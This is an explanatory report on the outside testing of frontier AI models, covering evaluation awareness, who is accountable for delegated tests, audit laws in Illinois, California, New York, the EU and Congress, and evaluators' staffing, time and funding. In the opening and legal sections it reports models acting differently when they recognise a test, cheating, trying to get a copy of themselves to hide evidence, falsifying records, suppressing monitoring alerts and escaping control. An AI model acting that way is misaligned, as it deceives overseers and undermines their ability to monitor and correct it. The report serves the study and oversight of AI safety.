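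This is fairly reassuring about those tests, but Meta admits that its method has limits. The model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Some questions may also be more obviously artificial and easier, which would produce the same pattern even if suspicion had no effect. The reassurance also came from Meta, whose own model had weakened the outside assessment.

An experiment on OpenAI's o3 gives better evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour, because the researchers altered the model's reasoning directly. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that removing thoughts about testing raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and that inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. A test that o3 recognised could therefore have understated its rate of covert actions by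 nearly half.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal every case in which it is aware of being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken awareness 6.5 per cent of the time, while the model wrote about being in a test only 0.8 per cent of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals connected with this awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same tools. Apollo would benefit from that access, but it is hard to see how outsiders could otherwise check for awareness that a model never puts into words.

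Even a good result can be hard to interpret. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform after learning that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52 per cent of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. The model may have answered correctly because it does not tend to underperform in such situations, or because it recognised the test.

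Apollo Research also declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *Scheming research* page. Ivanov, in a forum post that quotes Anthropic's documentation, says that Apollo gave the model's strong evaluation awareness as a reason. Apollo had received its first version of the model on 24 January, less than two weeks before the release. Declining was probably more useful than publishing a clean result with a warning, since people would have repeated the result without the warning.

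Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this may not be good news. The model may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without writing it down.

METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, because OpenAI had evidently been able to notice and report it. If a future model showed much less bad behaviour, METR would worry that the model had learned to hide it. The incidents OpenAI shared already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR doesn't think an ordinary pre-release test can tell a better-behaved model from one that is better at evading monitors. To do that, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

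### How far the results carry

Evaluators are fairly open about the limits of their tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, said that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively. She said that moving from one model to a whole product, and then to several agents working together, adds more sources of variation at each step.

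Sometimes a result doesn't even carry over to another test. Apollo tested models for simpler abilities that scheming might require, and tried to use the results to predict how the models would behave in its full scheming tests. It reported in a research note that the simpler tests had limited predictive power. Behaviour among millions of users is likely to be even harder to predict than behaviour in another test at the same laboratory.

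Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, considers test results among the industry's best evidence about safety, though he finds it hard to say whether they are sufficient at any given time. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they aren't pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, is more pessimistic. He has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them when the models believe nobody is watching.

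## Accountability when work is delegated

When an outside test misses or causes a danger, the people harmed will want to know who is accountable. The developer and the evaluator it hired can blame each other, because the evaluator ran the test but the developer set the terms.

### Why responsibility stays with the developer

The usual argument is that whoever can prevent harm has a duty to prevent it, and only the developer can change a model, withhold it or stop it. The developer keeps these powers when it hires a tester, so it also keeps the duty. By the same reasoning, the shop with the customer agent may pay a firm to look for leaks but is still responsible for preventing them, because it put the agent on its website and can take it off.

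Developers have kept the decision to release a model, so it would be odd for them to hand the blame to others. The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 have accepted that they are responsible, at least in general terms. CNBC quotes this line from the one-page accord: "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

The first premise makes more sense if it ties the duty to the time when the company still had control, because control can end. OpenAI had control of gpt-oss before it released the weights, but it can't recall the copies that people have since downloaded. If the premise covered only current control, OpenAI would have no duty concerning those copies.

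A developer can also control work that it lacks the expertise to judge. It hires virologists because its own staff can't assess a virology protocol, and nobody can blame it for missing what only a virologist would see. Its duty is to take reasonable care, which means choosing competent people, giving them enough time and access, and acting on what they find. Hiring an outsider is one way to meet that duty, and is later some evidence that the company met it.

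### A contractor, a volunteer and an auditor

The second premise is weakest when a contractor runs the test environment. In the Irregular incident, the contractor was better placed than the developers to close the internet connection, so control over the harm was divided. But the developers had chosen the contractor, supplied models with weakened safeguards, and could have watched the runs more closely. Both sides had a duty, and the contractor's failure doesn't excuse the developers from theirs.

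*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would let organisations that verify developers' safety subcontract part of an assessment. The subcontractor would take on every obligation that applies to that part, while the verifier would remain "fully responsible" for the whole. Developers and their testers could adopt the same rule. They would sometimes pay for the same check twice, but that would be worthwhile to keep each side from assuming that the other had done it.

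When a volunteer publishes a flaw early, she and the organisation can share the blame for the harm that follows. Suppose she discovers that a hidden message makes the shop's agent reveal addresses, and posts the message online on Monday. The shop repairs the agent on Thursday, and in the meantime strangers copy her trick. She chose the timing, but the shop could have switched the agent off on Monday afternoon. If she had reported the flaw in the spring and heard nothing, most of the blame would be the shop's. The shop can refuse her a bounty or the protection of its safe harbor, but it has little other power over her because she may never have agreed to its rules.

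Responsibility is hardest to assign when an auditor signs a wrong opinion, because other people act on it. Suppose she certifies that a developer's classifiers cover all its products, and a hospital buys one of them because of her certificate. If the developer gave her false records, the fault is mainly the developer's. If she never looked at the records, she has wronged the hospital, since she alone controlled what she signed, but the developer is still responsible for selling an unprotected product.

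People disagree about whether a developer should be able to use an auditor's certificate as a defence. If the certificate ended the developer's liability, hiring an auditor would transfer the duty to someone who can't change the model and probably can't pay for the damage.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses an early version of a California bill that would have given civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model that an approved private body had certified. Supporters can argue that immunity would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also give them a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

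The legislature dropped the immunity that the earlier version of the bill included. Under the law that the governor signed in September, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A court can therefore give a developer credit for a thorough audit and still find the developer liable. This fits the argument from control better than the earlier version did.

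### What contracts can settle

Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and agreed rules of engagement among the legal safeguards for outside testing. These documents can specify which systems outside testers may test, which methods they may use, what they must keep secret, and how quickly each side must tell the other when something goes wrong. They can also include an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses.

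An indemnity is worth only what the party giving it can pay. Suppose a testing firm's mistake lets a model break into a stranger's network and cause $20 million of damage. The developer pays the stranger and claims the money back from the firm under its indemnity, but the firm has $5 million of insurance and little else, so the developer ends up paying about $15 million. If the developer had indemnified the firm instead, the developer would pay the full $20 million, and the firm would have less reason to check its network beforehand. A sensible compromise might be for the firm to bear losses up to the amount it can insure and for the developer to bear the rest.

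A contract divides liability between the parties, but it can't normally take away an outsider's right to sue either of them, because the outsider didn't sign it. It also can't cancel a regulator's fine or a criminal charge.

The notice clause in a contractor's agreement may matter more than it seems to. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has occurred, but it doesn't mention what the developer's contractor knows. If a contractor took six days to tell the developer, as UK AISI did with OpenAI in the summer, the state might not hear for nine days. A contract that required the contractor to call within 24 hours would cut this to four days.

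Contracts can also stop people from reporting problems. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act forbids developers to use contracts to stop certain employees from disclosing violations. This protection covers only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, which on a plain reading excludes an outside evaluator's staff. Illinois must also set up a way for the public to report incidents. Those staff could presumably use it, but doing so might breach their non-disclosure agreements.

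### What developers have promised

Besides their contracts, developers have made public promises in their safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere's lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

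The governance scores are the most relevant to accountability. The median company scored 20 per cent, although a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 75 per cent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score on having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and it scored 75 per cent. G42, Microsoft and Cohere each scored 25 per cent for mentioning something similar.

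Stelling and colleagues also found that most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development. It is often unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Outsiders can't hold a company to a step it has only said it may consider.

The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, and they come from an earlier paper that one of the same researchers led. The scores also measure what companies had written down, which may be more or less than what they do. They date from 2025, before METR moved into Anthropic's offices, so they don't reflect the access evaluators have gained since. But a company can withdraw access it granted voluntarily, and Stelling and colleagues found revisions to the frameworks that weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation.

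### Audits under state law

Illinois has gone furthest in turning such promises into legal duties. The Act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028 these developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance.

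The auditor must have access to all the material she reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may stop her from copying anything or taking notes out of the building. Her report must describe any material departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose her methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state.

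Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on her findings. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether, for example, Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic. The Act also doesn't stop a developer from choosing and paying its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did under the old rules.

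The audit checks whether a company did what the law and its own framework require, but not whether the framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe.

If the company fails to have the audit done, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A $3 million penalty is at most 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the Act covers, and far less for OpenAI or Anthropic. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that it expressly rules out private lawsuits. The penalties that Levi and colleagues describe all fall on developers. An auditor who signs a careless opinion would probably have more to fear from damage to her reputation, or from a claim under ordinary law, than from the Act.

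The attack on Hugging Face may not have counted as a critical safety incident under the Act. Three of the four definitions require injury, death or catastrophic damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during tests designed to bring it out. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records during a test of hacking, so the attack might qualify, but lawyers could take much longer than 72 hours to settle the question.

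Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that neither New York's nor California's law on frontier developers requires an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, like Illinois's law, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, while California allows 15 days. Employees in California can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, but New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

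SB 813 creates a system of voluntary audits in California. By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", and procedures for suspending those that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. A companion law, AB 1405, creates the state's register of AI auditors. Lawmakers have begun to regulate auditors before requiring any developer to hire them, which gives the profession time to grow.

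### European and federal rules

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk. They can demonstrate compliance by signing its Code of Practice, under which they submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The provider is responsible for complying, whatever the evaluator concludes.

The United States has no comparable federal law. The White House accord encourages companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but it is voluntary. President Trump described it as "morally binding", which gives no one a right to enforce it, though a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment.

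The FRONTIER Act would replace that encouragement with two requirements. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, developers with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier.

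The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer had followed its precautions and whether those precautions were adequate. The bill treats them as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether they do. The government would receive each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer could not edit it first.

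A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The verifier would have no power to stop the model, but the Secretary could then order the developer to suspend it, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying.

The bill protects verifiers far more than developers. A developer could pay up to $1 million a day for each violation. A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The injured person would have to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. The bill also forbids verifiers from knowingly misrepresenting their findings, but its section on verification sets no fine for doing so.

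There is a reasonable case for giving evaluators some immunity. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and no organisation of that size could pay for a disaster costing more than $1 billion, one of the bill's thresholds for a catastrophe. Without protection, competent evaluators might refuse the work. Victims could still sue the developer, which is the right party to hold liable if liability should follow control.

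But the immunity would protect careless verifiers as well as unlucky ones. Fathom, which helped to draft the bill, praises it for holding both companies and verifiers accountable, and stresses that the government could revoke a bad verifier's licence. Losing a licence would be a serious punishment for a firm that only does verification, but less serious for a large consultancy, and it wouldn't compensate anybody. Capping damages at an amount verifiers could insure would give them more reason to be careful than immunity would.

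| Law or agreement | Who must undergo a check | Who checks | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | Outside evaluators with "appropriate" access | The provider, under the AI Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500 million, from 2028 | A third party that the developer hires | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Approved verifiers, if a company wants one | Whoever is liable under existing law |
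| New York RAISE Act | Nobody, as far as independent audits go | No outside auditor | The developer, but private parties can't sue under the Act |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above two thresholds of revenue and spending | Auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest companies | The developer; verifiers only for wilful misconduct after a catastrophe |
| White House accord | Nobody | An outside auditor or evaluator, if the company agrees | Nobody |

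The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on the same subject, including Illinois's, so the audits under that law might never begin. The bill's prospects are uncertain. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it was still with a House committee and that its co-sponsor Jay Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

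No law has yet led to a compulsory audit of a frontier developer, but New York City has required independent bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers that use these tools to screen job applicants must have the tools audited every year and publish a summary of the results.

Few employers appear to have posted an audit. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports that students checked 391 employers and found audits posted by only 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only when a tool largely replaces or strongly influences a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its own tool does. An applicant who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or the law doesn't apply.

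Enforcement did little to clear this up. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency in charge had received two complaints in about two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one that seemed not to comply, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

Illinois has avoided the worst of these problems, because computing power and revenue are easier to establish than how much software influenced a manager. The state will also know which developers should report to it. But somebody there will have to read the reports and be able to recognise a poor one.

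### California's suit against OpenAI

Governments can also use older laws. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports his claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a large number of people.

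Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The environment was OpenAI's own, so the court can decide the case without considering delegation. But the allegation is about the choice to run the test, and a developer makes the same choice when it sends a model to a contractor. If the state wins on this point, developers will have trouble arguing that an accident in a contractor's environment was solely the contractor's responsibility. The suit also names 100 unidentified defendants, a common practice that lets the state add others later.

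OpenAI's spokesman objected that California's suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he lists the steps OpenAI has taken since the attack, including publishing independent reports on it. Those reports may help to show that OpenAI responded responsibly, but they are less useful for showing that it took enough care beforehand, because METR and Redwood's terms didn't allow them to assess that.

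The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for the company. A court could count violations differently. The other remedies are a greater threat to OpenAI, and include court orders to change its practices and give up profits from any misconduct. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

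The figure of 80 came from OpenAI, and Bonta also cites the company's published admission that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers may conclude it is safer to publish less, or to press outside evaluators for more redactions. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce that temptation, because a company that stayed silent about an incident would be breaking the law as well.

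## The supply of qualified people, time and money

Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, and Congress is considering a stricter rule, but few organisations could do such audits today. How much an evaluator can do depends on how many qualified people it has, how long they get with a model before its release, and how much it can spend on salaries and computing. Having more of one of these does not easily make up for a shortage of another.

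For a pre-release test, time usually runs out first, because the developer has a launch date in mind. Embedded teams and incident investigations can take months, so they depend more on experienced people. Bug bounties and open contests attract plenty of people but need skilled staff to sort the submissions.

Money matters most for the hardest hacking tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked to build a benchmark in which models must exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He says that to build it responsibly, he would have to buy details of such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing began. One developer told him that its model could look for new flaws on the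 open internet instead, which would save money but put real systems at risk.

### Staff and funding

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. The increase is large, although the figures aren't fully comparable because donors may pay a commitment over several years.

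METR first received funding on an institutional scale through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that committed about $38 million to METR and the think tank RAND in October 2024, according to RAND (2024). METR now also lists several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and UK AISI among its supporters, and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers.

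METR's staff has grown much more slowly than its funding. METR had about 35 employees in the summer, and in October CNBC still counted fewer than 50 full-time staff. Six of them, more than a tenth of the total, now work inside Anthropic.

Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, says the problem is a shortage of talent, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000. At that rate, $71 million would pay about 140 people for a year, though METR also has other costs. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) reports that Barnes would ideally like a team many times larger, and that governments, companies and religious groups have asked METR for help.

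Other evaluators have also raised money. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on tasks from particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its growth adds less to safety testing than readers might assume from these figures, because a firm that measures how well a model does office work may not be able to investigate sabotage.

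*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. Evaluators would receive only a small part of that money, but 0.2 per cent of it would be $80 million a year, more than METR raised in its record six months.

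Stan points out that outside scrutiny of developers would then depend on how highly investors value those developers. If the developers' share prices fell, evaluators could lose funding just as the developers came under more pressure to cut costs. METR's rule on donations would reduce this risk for METR, but would also stop it from taking some of the new money.

Government institutes need money for computing and staff, but their testing also depends on keeping people long enough to build up experience. A draft bill that Trahan and Jay Obernolte released before the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that CAISI's head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after only three months in the job.

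Developers and outside evaluators compete for the same people. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. He thinks access may tempt outside experts even more than pay, since many important decisions and discoveries happen inside the companies. When a developer hires one of its critics, there is one fewer potential outside evaluator. When an evaluation organisation recruits from another safety group, the total number of qualified people stays the same.

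### The time allowed before release

METR complained in 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 "in a relatively short time". TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's warning that it had used only simple software around the model and expected better scores with more effort. A rushed test can therefore make a model look less capable than it is. Later that year, METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release.

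| Model | Outside tester | Time with the model before release |
|---|---|---|
| o3, 2025 | METR | "Relatively short" |
| GPT-5, 2025 | METR | Four weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Apollo | Less than two weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | SecureBio | Four business days |

The table mixes different testers and kinds of test, so it can't establish a trend. Of the test periods of known length, only METR's four weeks with GPT-5 met the minimum of 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend. In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

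The number of days also overstates how much testing an evaluator can do. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits the number of requests. If a team needs 10,000 runs and the connection allows 1,000 a day, it would finish in ten days alone but need 40 if it shared the connection equally with three other teams. Hiring more staff wouldn't shorten that time, and adding a fifth team would slow down the other four unless the developer raised the limit.

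Developers can find more time when someone with enough power asks for it, but outside evaluators can't order a delay. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6, which Sam Altman hoped would follow a couple of weeks after a limited preview. OpenAI could evidently accept a delay of a few weeks. It describes the period before general release as its most extensive evaluation yet, and says it worked with expert organisations during the preview to test and strengthen the safeguards.

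Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, argues for testing models during training instead of just before release. A capable enough model with bad aims could do harm inside the company before release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Earlier testing would also make evaluators' work less tied to the launch date. But a half-trained model keeps changing, so they would still have to repeat some tests on the finished one.

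### How many people the work needs

How many people are needed depends heavily on what evaluators are supposed to check. METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring took two people three weeks, or six person-weeks. If five developers each had four such tests a year, they would need 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 person-weeks. At 44 working weeks a year, that is about 2.7 full-time people, which even a small non-profit could provide.

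But one exercise doesn't cover every danger. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes separate assessments of whether a model has bad aims, whether the developer could catch it doing serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. Adding biological weapons and hacking makes five areas. If each area needs its own six-week exercise, the total rises to 600 person-weeks.

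Developers may also release models more often than four times a year. At one every six weeks, or about nine a year, testing each model in all five areas would take 1,350 person-weeks. If every developer also had six outsiders working inside it all year, as Anthropic now has from METR, that would take another 1,320 person-weeks (5 developers × 6 people × 44 weeks).

| Work at five developers | Person-weeks a year | Full-time people |
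|---|---|---|
| Four exercises a year at each | 120 | 2.7 |
| The same, in five risk areas | 600 | 13.6 |
| Nine models a year, in five risk areas | 1,350 | 30.7 |
| The same, plus six embedded people at each | 2,670 | 60.7 |

These figures include only the testing itself. If evaluators spend as much time again building tests, negotiating access, protecting secrets and writing reports, the last row comes to about 120 people. An embedded team would do some of the testing in the other rows, which would reduce the total. But engagements can be much larger than six person-weeks. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, with six people for four months, will take about 104 person-weeks, nearly as many as the whole first row.

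Developers release models at uneven intervals. If three of them launch models in the same fortnight, an evaluator with enough people for an average month will have to turn at least one down or test all three badly.

Sixty people would be easily affordable. Even at METR's top advertised salary, they would cost about $30 million a year, less than half of what METR raised in six months. The hard part is finding 60 people who can do the work and haven't already joined a developer.

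Evaluators could reduce the number by assessing whole companies at regular intervals instead of testing every release, as METR did in a pilot in early 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concludes that these companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without any human's knowledge. On the assumptions above, two rounds a year at five developers, in all five areas, would take 300 person-weeks, or about seven people. But a developer could train and start using a much more dangerous model between rounds, so evaluators would still need a way to respond to a sudden jump in abilities.

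### Access or capacity

In 2024 METR's staff accepted they were short of capacity and couldn't promise thorough tests for every leading developer at short notice. But they argued that developers' reluctance to share access and information was the larger obstacle. A few people could have done some useful work, such as commenting on a developer's test plan or observing from inside the company. At the time METR seemed to have had no special access to new models since 2023, so a larger staff would have had little to do.

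In its correction about auditing, METR wrote that its future role would depend on access and on hiring enough talented people without taking them away from its main priority, the science of testing.

Two years later, better evidence supports the view that the sector is too small. METR has money, but it also has vacancies it can't fill, and its staff have to divide their time between companies. Kevin Werbach, who directs an accountable AI lab at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CNBC that the group of organisations doing this work is "not robust enough right now".

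Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, puts more weight on access. He told Axios that because developers share their private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this is why tests are short and evaluators have only limited connections to the models. More staff would let evaluators do more work but would not give them more bargaining power with developers.

Each side seems to be right about a different developer. At Anthropic, METR has access to most of what it needs to judge risk, and the number of people it can send probably limits its work more than the remaining exclusions do. At OpenAI, access still limited METR more than staffing did in November, when METR received a narrower task than it had asked for.

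Better access also makes the shortage of people worse, because it gives evaluators much more to examine. But it may eventually help with recruitment. If experts join developers partly to see the most advanced models, an evaluator that offers the same access is more likely to attract them.

### Volunteers, consultancies and AI agents

Volunteers are the cheapest people to add, but they can do only some of the work. Thousands of people can attack a public product, but a developer won't let that many read its internal records. Building tests is a more promising job because it doesn't require access to a secret model. In December 2023 METR offered a bounty for ideas, detailed specifications and working versions of difficult tasks for AI agents. Its staff didn't have to invent every task themselves, though they still had to decide which submissions were good enough.

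Large consultancies have more people than all the specialist evaluators combined, and they can move staff to whichever client is about to release a model. They also have long experience checking whether a company follows its own rules, so they could probably do much of the work that Illinois will require. Far fewer of their employees can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities. Accenture bought Faculty and is using Faculty's specialists at Anthropic, but the purchase doesn't by itself increase the number of specialists. A consultancy's other business with a developer can also compromise its independence.

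Another way to add capacity is to build tests once and let any developer use them, which was the US institute's aim when it chose Scale AI as its first outside evaluator in 2025. For example, if a test takes 30 person-weeks to build and two to run, five developers that each commission their own need 160 person-weeks, but only 40 if they share one. METR and RAND had a similar aim for their 2024 project, and promised to share their tools so that newer organisations could start more easily.

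Shared tests suit questions that stay the same from one model to the next. They are less useful when models quickly outgrow them, as has happened with many of the routine hacking tests. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, says there is "a crisis in benchmarking", and that if every model scores 95 per cent, developers may be training on the questions. When a test has to be replaced, someone must pay for another 30 weeks of work.

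AI agents could add the most capacity, because they can read or attack around the clock and evaluators can run many copies. In the Hugging Face inquiry, agents let three people get through far more evidence than they could have read themselves. Suppose agents do two-thirds of a six-week exercise and a person needs one week to check their work. The exercise then takes three person-weeks instead of six, and the 1,350 in the table falls to 675. If checking takes three weeks, the agents save only one person-week. The gain therefore depends mostly on how far evaluators can trust the agents, and the agents in the Hugging Face inquiry made mistakes that people had to catch.

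Agents also ease the shortage of people but increase the need for computing and access. They use the same limited connections to a model as human testers and can reach the limit much faster. Much of METR's computing comes from developers letting it use their models for free, so a developer that withdrew this access could slow METR's analysis as well as its tests. An evaluator could reduce this dependence by running models with public weights on its own machines, if it can afford the machines and the models are good enough.
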